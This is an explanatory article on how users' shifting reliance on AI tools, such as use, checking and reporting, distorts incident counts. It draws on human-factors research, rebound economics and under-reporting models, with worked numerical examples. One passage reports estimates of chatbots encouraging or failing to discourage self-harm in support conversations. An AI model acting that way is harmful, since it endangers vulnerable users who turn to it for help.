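# How changing user reliance distorts AI safety statistics

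## What incident statistics and reliance mean

AI safety statistics measure how often AI tools fail or do harm. Many are based on incidents, which are events someone could record in which an AI tool's failure led to harm or nearly did, such as a patient taking a wrong drug dose given by a chatbot or a driverless car hitting a cyclist. Regulators, companies and journalists read incident figures as evidence on whether AI is getting safer. But many incidents require both a failure by the tool and a person who acted on it or let it through. People change how they use a tool as their opinion of it changes, so the figures change with users' habits as well as with the tool's quality. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described much of this behaviour in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed.

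### Counts, rates and comparisons

Incident figures circulate in three forms, the simplest of which is a raw count. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey, cites counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These counts don't adjust for how much people used AI each year. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about a fifth.

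An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in miles, sessions, conversations or tasks. For example, published figures from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse in about 271 million miles through June 2026, or roughly one per 90 million miles.

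A comparison measures the tool against people working without it. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 55 more such crashes over the same distance in the same cities, which means its cars had 95% fewer. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so some involve no failure by the car. A comparison is more reliable when the two sides are closely matched. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles, therefore drew its human benchmark from the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Without that matching, a fleet that kept to easy streets would look safer than it is.

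Driverless taxis are an easy case, though, because the passenger does not steer and the odometer measures exposure. A person using a chatbot or coding assistant chooses the task, reads the output and decides whether to act on it, and all three can change from month to month.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a user does with a tool: how often they use it, for which tasks, and how far they act on its output without checking. Perceived reliability is the user's belief about how often the tool is right, which may be false. In everyday speech, people call both "trust".

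Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that is still a standard reference, distinguishes trust from reliance using a model from social psychology. In this model, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In these terms, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Other researchers treat trust as the belief itself, the probability that a person assigns to the system being right. The choice between these definitions matters little for reading incident figures, because trust is a state of mind under both, and only behaviour such as reliance can produce an incident.

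People can rely on a system less or more than their trust in it would suggest. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Time pressure can also increase reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on language models. They suggest that users whose task demands more than they can process may accept the output unverified, even when they have little confidence in it. Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, for example when their employer has withdrawn the older tool.

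Default settings also change what people rely on, but less noticeably. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of the code for a navigational beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the first was at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft. The crew picked the first entry out of habit, and the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and hit a mountainside. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, opens with this accident. It could have happened without the pilots ever considering how reliable the list was. A different sort order would have changed what they relied on, even if their beliefs had stayed the same.

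Habit can also keep reliance constant while trust changes. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could set each subsystem to manual or automatic control. One subsystem failed occasionally. By this account, participants rarely changed these settings within a session, even after a failure.

A survey of how much people trust an AI tool is a poor substitute for a record of how they use it, but good records are scarce. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that used objective metrics to measure whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, that is, accepted it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Of 729 search results, 22 papers qualified, and 20 of those studied novices.

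### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The four terms usually used to describe good and bad reliance come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of research on automation in aviation, manufacturing, transport and medicine.

*Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. In a typical case, an operator hands a task to the machine because they trust it more than their own manual skill. Parasuraman and Riley thought such choices were hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact and individuals differ widely. Two of the studies they reviewed found no relationship between people's attitudes to automation and their actual reliance on it.

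*Misuse* here means overreliance, or relying on automation more than its performance warrants. In AI policy, the word usually means malicious use, such as fraud with a chatbot. In an example of overreliance, a person in a flight simulator caught over 70% of engine malfunctions when watching for them unaided, but far fewer once automation monitored the engines and the person had other tasks to do.

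*Disuse* is the opposite, neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which lead operators to ignore a warning system, respond to it slowly or physically disable it. False alarms often outnumber true ones because the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose it is present in one check out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of the real cases but also sounds in 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 checks it gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten are false. Users can therefore learn to ignore a detector that performs very well in a laboratory.

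*Abuse* is automation that designers or managers impose without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. On 6 January 1996, a Washington Metrorail train failed to stop at Shady Grove station in Maryland, ran about 470 feet into the yard beyond and struck a standing train. The collision killed the moving train's operator (NTSB, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train*, 1996). A policy of refusing operators manual control in bad weather contributed to the accident, and the 1997 review includes it among its examples of abuse. Abuse matters for statistics because a manager's order can increase reliance overnight without changing any user's opinion of the tool.

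People may rely too much on an automated aid (misuse) in one situation and too little on much the same aid (disuse) in another, so neither is a fixed trait of the person or the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and a computer aid judged whether each one did. When students saw the aid's verdict before answering, they tended to misuse it. Their estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and the pattern held whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In related experiments, students saw the verdict only after answering, and at the end they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count towards a small prize. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81%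 chose their own. Timing may not explain the whole reversal, because the first procedure measured reliance over many small judgments and the second measured it by a single choice about a reward.

Judging reliance therefore requires looking at how people treat both correct and incorrect output. A person who rejects everything an AI tool produces will catch all its errors but gain nothing from it. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the 1997 terms to tests of how well people work with current AI, recommends that testers measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

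### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See linked misuse and disuse to a mismatch between trust and what the system can do. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

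They added two properties that affect how trust changes. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is low, a large improvement in the tool changes trust only slightly. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust has low specificity may catch a chatbot inventing a legal citation and also stop asking it to fix spreadsheets, which it does well.

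Incident figures would be distorted even if users' trust matched a tool's capability perfectly. A sensible person checks a tool that fails once in 1,000 uses less than one that fails once in ten. As a tool improves, its users therefore check it less, and a larger share of the remaining failures gets through. Poor calibration can make the distortion larger or harder to predict, but it occurs whenever people check less because they believe a tool is more reliable.

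### Three things a reader may want to know

A person looking at an incident figure may have any of three quantities in mind.

One statistic is the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks, found by giving the tool the same questions each time and counting the wrong answers. A developer needs this rate to compare two versions. Stanford HAI reports such a rate for 26 leading models. Their "hallucination rates", which measure how readily a model asserts something false, ranged from 22% to 94% on one benchmark.

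Another measure is the harm per use in practice, when people bring their own tasks and may or may not check the answers. A hospital deciding whether to let its doctors consult a chatbot needs this measure. The last is total harm, which matters to an insurer or a health ministry. It can grow even as each use becomes safer, if the number of uses rises enough.

Even the fixed test reflects some assumptions about users, because somebody has to word the questions. In one test that Stanford HAI describes, models handled a false statement well when the prompt attributed it to another person, but badly when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%. A test set with few confidently mistaken users would have missed most of that drop.

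A tool's failure rate can fall while harm per use and total harm both rise. In an invented example, a tool is used 1,000 times a week and fails 40 times. Its users are wary and stop 30 of the failures, so 10 do harm. The developer then halves the failure rate to 20 in 1,000. Users notice the improvement and stop only 5 of every 20 failures, so 15 do harm per 1,000 uses, which is 50% more than before. They also triple their use to 3,000 a week, which brings the weekly total to 45 harmful failures, 4.5 times the original number.

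If someone records every one of those cases, the incident rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. That is correct as a measure of harm per real use, but as a measure of how often the tool fails, it gets both the size and the direction of the change wrong. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. After a scandal, users may start to check everything, which lowers the incident rate, and the developer takes credit for an improvement that came from the users' checking.

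Real incident records contain this kind of user behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 cases from the AI Incident Database and had three language models label whether people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The yearly number of such cases has grown as AI has spread, and they have made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the past decade. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models did the labelling, from accounts that may include little about what the user checked, but it is harder to doubt that the category is a lasting part of the record.

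### The loop

These pieces form a feedback loop. A tool works well for a while, so its users come to believe it is reliable. They use it more often, give it harder or riskier work and check its output less. More failures then go uncaught, even if the tool's failure rate hasn't risen. Eventually, users see or read about a bad failure. Perceived reliability drops, so people use the tool less, keep it to easy tasks and check its output more closely. Incidents become rarer even though nobody has repaired anything, and confidence begins to grow again.

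An employer's mandate or a default setting can interrupt the loop by keeping reliance the same when users' beliefs about a tool change. Users can also be slow to notice that a tool has got better or worse, which delays the loop. Published statistics affect the loop too, because a widely reported rise in AI incidents can make people more careful and so reduce the next year's count, even if the tool hasn't changed.

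## How user behaviour enters an incident rate

A tool's failure becomes an entry in an incident database only after several things have happened. Someone used the tool, the tool got something wrong, nobody stopped the mistake before it did harm, and then somebody reported it. Multiplying these stages together gives the number of reported incidents, R:

R = N × f × (1 − c) × q

N is the number of uses in the period, and the failure rate f is the share of those uses that produce a wrong output or action. The catch rate c is the share of failures that a person stops before they do harm, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. The reporting rate q is the share of harmful failures that the statistic includes.

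The formula is true almost by definition, because each rate is a share of what came through the previous stage. It counts every uncaught failure as harmful, but many wrong answers hurt nobody, so a fuller version would multiply by the share of uncaught failures that cause harm. The failure rate also depends on the tasks people bring to the tool, so it rises if they bring harder ones, even if the tool's score on a fixed test stays the same.

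### A better tool with more incidents

Suppose people use a tool 1 million times in its first year and it fails 1% of the time, producing 10,000 failures. Users catch 80% of them, and the other 2,000 cause harm. One in ten of those reaches the database, so the year's count is 200.

The developer then halves the failure rate to 0.5%. As in the earlier example, users respond by relying on the tool more. In the second year they use it 3 million times and catch only half of its failures. It fails 15,000 times, 7,500 of the failures do harm, and the database gains 750 entries. Dividing by use removes most of the increase, but reports per million uses still rise by 25%, from 200 to 250, although the tool fails half as often.

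The reverse case also starts from the first year, but a publicised failure frightens users while the developer leaves the tool unchanged. Use falls to 200,000, the remaining users catch 95% of failures, and the tool now produces 10 reports.

| | Uses (N) | Failure rate (f) | Catch rate (c) | Reporting rate (q) | Harmful failures | Reports (R) | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
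| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 80% | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 2, improved tool | 3,000,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 10% | 7,500 | 750 | 250 |
| Year 2, scandal and unchanged tool | 200,000 | 1% | 95% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 50 |

The reporting rate would probably rise above 10% after a scandal, because journalists and users start looking for similar cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes Google search trends in its statistical model to separate real changes in risk from bursts of reporting that follow publicity. In this example, though, the drop in user reliance outweighs any possible increase in reporting. Only 100 harmful failures remain, so even if people reported every one, the count would be half of what it was.

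### The break-even condition

Whether a count goes up or down after an improvement depends on how strongly users respond. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln R = ln N + ln f + ln(1 − c) + ln q

Differentiating with respect to ln f gives the percentage change in R for a 1% change in f:

response of R = 1 + e_N + e_(1−c) + e_q

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage by which that factor changes when f rises by 1%. The 1 at the front is the direct effect, since 1% fewer failures means 1% fewer reports if behaviour doesn't change. But people tend to use a better tool more and check it less, so e_N and e_(1−c) are usually negative. Reported incidents fall as the tool improves only if the three elasticities sum to more than −1. Dividing by N removes e_N, so reports per use fall only if e_(1−c) + e_q is more than −1.

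The changes in the example are much bigger than 1%, so checking it requires dividing one logarithm by another. Use tripled while the failure rate halved, so e_N = ln 3 / ln 0.5, or about −1.58. The share of failures getting through rose from 20% to 50%, so e_(1−c) = ln 2.5 / ln 0.5, or about −1.32. Reporting didn't change. The sum is about −2.91, far below −1, so the response of R is 1 − 2.91 = −1.91. Halving the failure rate therefore multiplies reports by 2 to the power 1.91, or about 3.75, which matches the increase from 200 to 750. Without N the response is −0.32, and 2 to the power 0.32 is about 1.25, which matches the 25% increase per use.

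With use tripled, users would have had to catch about 87% of failures, up from 80%, to keep the incident count at 200. The incident rate per use would have risen only if they caught fewer than 60%.

Small lapses matter most where checking is very good. A team whose catch rate drops from 99% to 98% lets twice as many failures through, while a drop from 50% to 49% lets through only 2% more. Less checking can cancel only a limited improvement in the failure rate. If users who catch 80% of failures start checking less, the harm from a given number of failures can grow at most fivefold, because at worst they catch none. Harm per use must therefore fall if the failure rate on their tasks falls more than fivefold. Total harm has no such limit because use can keep growing.

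Energy economists have studied nearly the same algebra for decades. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more, and this *rebound* uses up part of the saving. *The Rebound Effect* (Dimitropoulos and Sorrell, 2006) shows that the elasticity of energy use with respect to efficiency equals the elasticity of demand for useful work, minus one. The elasticity of demand for useful work is the sum of the elasticities for the number of devices, their size and how much people use them. If that sum is greater than one, better efficiency raises energy consumption, which economists call "backfire". The signs are the opposite of those for failure rates because an improvement raises efficiency but lowers a failure rate.

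Backfire seems to be rare in energy. In *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, Borenstein (2014) made illustrative calculations for car fuel economy and lighting and concluded that backfire was unlikely, although rebound probably reduces the savings significantly. This suggests it is safer to assume that changes in user behaviour will offset part of the improvement in AI tools than that they will usually make incidents rise. However, AI tools can backfire in an additional way, because users can respond to improvements by checking less as well as by using the tools more.

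In at least one field experiment, less checking seems to have outweighed the benefit of a better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters assessed job applications using AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Those with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent more time and effort on each CV. Other evidence is more mixed. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. People who rely on an AI too little don't necessarily do worse when they have a better one.

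These elasticities are hard to estimate from yearly figures because use also grows for reasons unrelated to reliability. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support about suicide or self-harm. The number rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The share in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of such conversations still grew by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. The tripling in use should not be read as a response to the improvement, because chatbots were spreading quickly anyway, and the break-even condition concerns only the extra use that better reliability causes.

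### Why a count does not identify the failure rate

The formula also makes it clear how little an incident count establishes by itself. All the tools in this table have 1 million uses and 200 reported incidents:

| Failure rate (f) | Catch rate (c) | Reporting rate (q) | Failures | Harmful failures | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 50% | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
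| 4% | 95% | 10% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

The failure rate varies a hundredfold and the number of people harmed 25-fold. More years of data don't help, because each year adds one count and three new unknowns, or four if the company keeps its usage figures private. Statisticians call such quantities *unidentified*, meaning that no amount of the same data would determine their values.

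The problem is well known in fields that rely on reported events. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out the usual model, in which events occur with mean λ and people report each with probability p, so the expected number of reports is λp. Many events that people rarely report can therefore produce the same count as a few that they nearly always report. For infectious diseases, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) concludes that a series of case counts alone is generally not enough to estimate the reporting probability.

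Adding explanatory variables to the model is of limited help. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) points out that the data do not show whether a given variable affects the events or the reporting of them. For example, if recorded AI incidents rise in months with heavy news coverage, the coverage may have prompted more reports, or a new product may have increased both coverage and harm.

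Repeat reports of the same incident make it possible to separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. They proved that nobody can separate the two rates using only the first report of each incident. But residents often report the same tree more than once. The first report establishes that the tree is down, and the later ones show how fast people report it. The estimated reporting rate is the number of later reports divided by the total time over which they could have arrived. If 100 trees receive 300 further reports over a combined 200 days, people report a fallen tree 1.5 times a day, and the first report comes after about 16 hours on average. Using this method, Liu and colleagues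 found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others.

The method is harder to apply to AI incidents because a chatbot's bad advice may reach only one person in a private conversation, whereas any passer-by can see a fallen tree in the street. The AI Incident Database does contain duplicates, with about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. However, the method needs independent reports, and these are largely news stories, which journalists pick up from one another. Even a perfect estimate of q would leave f and 1 − c multiplied together. Separating them requires measuring at least one of them directly, such as with a fixed test of the tool or an experiment with planted errors.

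Without such measurements, it is sensible to draw only limited conclusions from the counts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by type of failure and by how independently the AI was working. It reports the number in each group but draws no conclusion from the differences in size, because it covers only publicly documented incidents.

### Expected loss and the level of automation

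So far the catch rate has depended on users' choices, but an organisation can also set it by design. A bank can let an AI system approve loans by itself or require a clerk to confirm each one. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the expected loss from a single decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. The first two terms correspond to f and 1 − c. The formula has no reporting rate because it counts losses whether or not anyone reports them.

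The proof begins with a decision that causes loss only if it does harm, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm requires a failure, the probability of harm is P(F | A) × P(H | F, A). Srivastava and Sah then assume that P(F | A) = P(F), so the probability of failure does not depend on how much the organisation automates.

In one invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month using an AI model with a 3% failure rate, and each harmful failure costs an average of $50,000. With nearly full automation, 85% of failures go through, which gives 25.5 incidents and an expected loss of $1,275,000 a month. With the same model but human review of most decisions, 15% go through and the expected loss is $225,000. Review that costs $100,000 a month is therefore well worth the money.

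Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula, less successfully, to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a faulty software update. They set the automation level at 0.9, use the same number as the probability that a failure does harm, put the maximum loss at $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98. But $440 million was a single loss, not an average over many such updates, so it is weak evidence of how often they fail. The calculation also has the identification problem, since a failure probability of 0.9 and a 0.98 chance of harm would fit the loss equally well.

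The assumption that failure is independent of automation may not always hold. It can hold for a single output that a person reviews before anything happens. For example, the model gives the same answer on a loan application whether or not a clerk will read it. Srivastava and Sah themselves list ways the assumption could fail. Organisations may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or the system may receive more unusual cases because it handles more decisions. They add that Knight Capital's automation may have discouraged testing.

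Data on AI agents, which take many actions in sequence, suggest that human supervision is related to how often the agents fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on very simple tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks fail more often, failures are more common where there is less supervision. The company's figures for its own staff suggest the opposite link, with fewer failures where there is less supervision. Between August and December 2025, its coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Comparing different tasks could therefore make automation look riskier than it is, while comparing different periods could make it look safer than it is.

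Automation can also directly cause agents to fail at a task, because more of their mistakes go uncorrected. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes 20 steps without error only about 36% of the time. A reviewer who corrected every mistake as it happened would prevent the other 64% of runs from going wrong.

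How often an agent recovers from errors greatly affects how many of its runs fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and an error still present has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of recovering from an error, about 60% do. These probabilities are illustrative, but the paper also examines 95 real failed runs, labelled by an AI model. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

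Counting each step as a separate decision doesn't fully save the assumption either, because the evidence that Wang and colleagues review suggests that agents make more errors after an earlier one. If failure does depend on automation, a change in A affects the loss through both the number of failures and the share of them that do harm. In the lending example, suppose that full automation also doubled the failure rate to 6%. The monthly loss would be $2.55 million instead of $1.275 million, and an estimate that held P(F) fixed would miss half of it. Organisations that run agents therefore need to measure failures separately at each level of supervision they are considering.

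### Whether only actual harm matters

A patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is harmed just as much even if the chatbot fails less often than it did last year. One could therefore argue that only harm is worth measuring, and that a figure which includes users' behaviour needs no correction. Safety engineers have long held a similar view. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety, like car safety, can only be judged in the context of use, and notes that features such as seat belts can lead people to take more risks.

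Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that when a model writes a phishing email, the email itself is ordinary and the malicious part is a web page the model never sees. Whether an output is safe therefore depends mostly on circumstances outside the model. But they are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, and say that studying models makes sense for harm from overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

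Preventing harm is the goal, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify relying on incident counts, because R measures reported harm, and q can change while harm stays the same. Even a perfect record of harm wouldn't be enough to decide what to do about it. The developer needs to repair the tool if harm rises because the tool has got worse, but if harm rises because people have stopped checking, a better model might make matters worse.

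A fall in harm can be misleading too. In the scandal example, harmful failures dropped from 2,000 to 100, but the number of uses also fell by 800,000, and whatever people did instead had its own risks. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something more dangerous.

A developer deciding whether a new version is ready for release should start with f on a fixed set of tasks, because the catch rate, c, is unknown until people use the version in practice. Whether release will reduce harm per use depends on f × (1 − c), so the developer also needs a forecast of how users will react, ideally from a trial. In the worked example, the improved version caused 2,500 harmful failures per million uses because people checked less, when it would have caused 1,000 if they had kept checking as before.

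Insurers need to estimate expected harm, which depends on severity as well as probability. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a premium based on severity × probability × exposure, adjusted for the system's design, the sector and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Because claims data are scarce and go out of date quickly, they suggest estimating the probability from performance tests. If those tests cover only the AI, they measure f, whereas claims depend on f × (1 − c). An insurer that halved its price per use when the example tool's failure rate halved would be charging for 1,000 harmful failures per million uses and paying for 2,500. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to offer discounts for safeguards and to obtain usage data from AI companies, including logs that show whether human checkpoints are working as designed.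 Using such logs would bring the price closer to the real risk.

A regulator who requires a person to approve an AI system's decisions needs to know c, the share of failures that person stops. Neither the incident count nor the model's test score provides it. Srivastava and Sah suggest that liability could be divided in the same way, with developers answering mainly for P(F) and the organisations that use their systems for P(H | F, A). These responsibilities are hard to separate if a more reliable model makes reviewers less attentive. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, suggests that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as its errors become rarer. A regulator who approved a review procedure for one version of a system would therefore need to test it again after a major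 upgrade, even if the upgrade made the system more accurate.

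## How people judge a tool's reliability and revise the judgment

Whether a better tool leads to more incidents depends on how users respond to the improvement, but users never see the failure rate. They estimate it from what they expected at the start, the results they notice, what other people tell them and how competent the output sounds. They can therefore miss a real change in the tool's reliability or perceive one that hasn't happened.

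### First impressions

People tend to expect a lot from a machine at first. In one of the soldier-spotting experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues told students that either a computer aid or a previous participant would help them with 200 slides, and that the help would not be perfect. Before seeing any slides, the students predicted that the computer would make about 14 errors, which is 93% accuracy. They expected about 46 errors from the person, or 77% accuracy, in a task where guessing gets half the answers right.

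Language models get a similar head start. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer tricky questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss some of them by text with an advisor, who argued for an assigned answer. When the advisor disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, a language model persuaded the participant 83% of the time and a human advisor 50%. Of the participants who talked to the model, 94% later identified it as an AI, but nobody had told them which kind of advisor they had, so the gap may come as much from how well the model argued as from what people expect of machines.

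Expectations alone seem to affect how much people rely on advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

A high initial estimate of a tool's reliability can fall further than it can rise. Someone who expects 93% accuracy will, on average, be disappointed by a tool that is right 90% of the time, even if they would be right only 75% of the time without it.

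### Trust after a fault

Lee and Moray's orange juice plant experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, are the classic measurements of how trust changes after a failure. Participants ran the plant's three subsystems for two hours a day over three days. Periodic faults occurred under both manual and automatic control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

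Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis on these experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affected trust for several trials. According to Lee and See, the effect is largest immediately after the fault and then fades roughly exponentially. Trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it.

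Operators weighed their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, and leaned towards manual control when they trusted themselves more. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. Participants rarely changed their settings within a session, so some of that share must come from their stable biases, and the percentages do not measure how strongly people react to each fault.

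Self-confidence can be mistaken too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The same failure may therefore lead experts, who can manage without the tool, to stop using it while novices continue.

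FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a 2021 attempt to repeat an experiment by Muir and Moray, related to the plant studies, did not reproduce the original pattern. The original experiment is a source for several common claims about trust, including the claim that trust depends most on a system's worst behaviour.

### A simple updating rule

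A short formula captures the main features of these results. Let p be perceived reliability, and let x be 1 if the tool seems to have worked on this occasion and 0 if it seems to have failed. After each use,

new p = p + α(x − p)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person reacts to the latest result. On days when they don't use the tool, p stays the same. They keep using it as long as p is above some threshold, such as how often they think they would be right without it.

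Suppose someone starts with p at 93%, like the average student in the soldier experiment, and thinks they would be right 80% of the time unaided. If α is 0.1, one failure lowers p to about 84% and they keep using the tool, but a second failure in a row lowers it to about 75% and they stop. If α is 0.2, a single failure lowers p to about 74% and they stop. When α is 0.1, a failure's effect on p shrinks by a tenth with each further use, so it halves after about seven uses.

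The rule treats all failures alike, but Lee and See cite evidence that a small fault with unpredictable results harms trust more than a large, constant one that operators can learn to allow for.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students on how errors affect trust in a decision aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve them. In an earlier experiment by Moes and colleagues, described in the 2001 Army report, researchers told students after 200 trials that their aid had made half as many errors as they had, and 67% still chose to ignore the aid.

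The best-known study of this behaviour is by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well real MBA students had done. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- The model group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students and learned how accurate each one was.
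- The human group made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how accurate they were.
- The model-and-human group made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, with the true result each time.
- The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether to use their own estimates or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform them. This aversion appeared across five studies with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, and the model outperformed the humans in all of them. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

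Participants had to make one choice for all ten forecasts, whereas a chatbot user annoyed by a wrong answer can stop asking about that subject and keep asking about others. Reactions to language models also seem to vary more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about their experience of hallucinations, or invented facts. Of the respondents, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some who lost trust had not known about hallucinations before the survey, and probably lost it when they saw the example there.

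### Learning only from use

A person who stops using a tool also stops learning about it. If users quit after any failure in their first three tries, about 27% will abandon a tool that is right 90% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and about 3% will abandon one that is right 99% of the time (1 − 0.99³).

Suppose the developer improves the 90% tool to 99%. The users who stayed will find out as they use it, but the 27% who left will not, and their estimate of its reliability will stay as low as it was after the failure. If a 99% tool deteriorates to 90%, nearly all of its users are still using it and can notice the change. Unwarranted distrust therefore tends to last longer than unwarranted trust, provided failures are easy to see.

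Few people are as strict as this. If only three in ten of the people who saw a failure gave up, about 8% would abandon the 90% tool and about 1% would abandon the 99% tool. The worse tool would still lose nine times as many users.

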